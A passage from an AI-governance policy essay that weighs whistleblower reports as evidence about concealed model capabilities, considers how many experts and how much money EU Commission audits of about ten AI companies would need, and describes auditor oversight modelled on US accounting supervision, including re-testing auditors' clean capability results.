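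OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* says employees may report to government agencies, including California's attorney general, and offers them an anonymous line. A whistleblower's report could immediately overturn a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but the absence of reports is only weak evidence for that claim. Suppose 20 employees know about a concealed capability and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 67%, so hearing nothing multiplies the odds that no such capability is being concealed by only about 1.5. If fear halves each person's chance of reporting, that factor falls to about 1.2.

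Brundage and colleagues suggest bounties at AAL-4 for whistleblowers who reveal theft or unaccounted-for computing. Bounties could make reports more likely, but employees can't report a capability they haven't discovered.

### Who would do the work?

METR has placed six people at Anthropic. If the Commission did the same at each of the ten or so companies that received its safety questions, it would need about 60 people, 50% more than the AI Office's entire safety staff in June. An AAL-2 audit of all ten companies might cost $10 million or more, which is modest compared with what developers spend on computing, so enough experts may be harder to find than the money.

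Many of those experts also own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit but let other specialists take part if they disclose their shares. Banning all shareholders could leave too few qualified people.

The Commission can appoint outside experts, which would let its own staff focus on checking their work. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for private auditors, overseen by a body modelled on the US board that supervises accounting firms. This body would examine the quality of audits and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. To check claims that a model lacks a capability, its staff could take a sample of clean results and try to elicit the capability themselves. If they often succeeded where the auditors had failed, the regulator would know that the auditors' other clean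 results were unreliable too.
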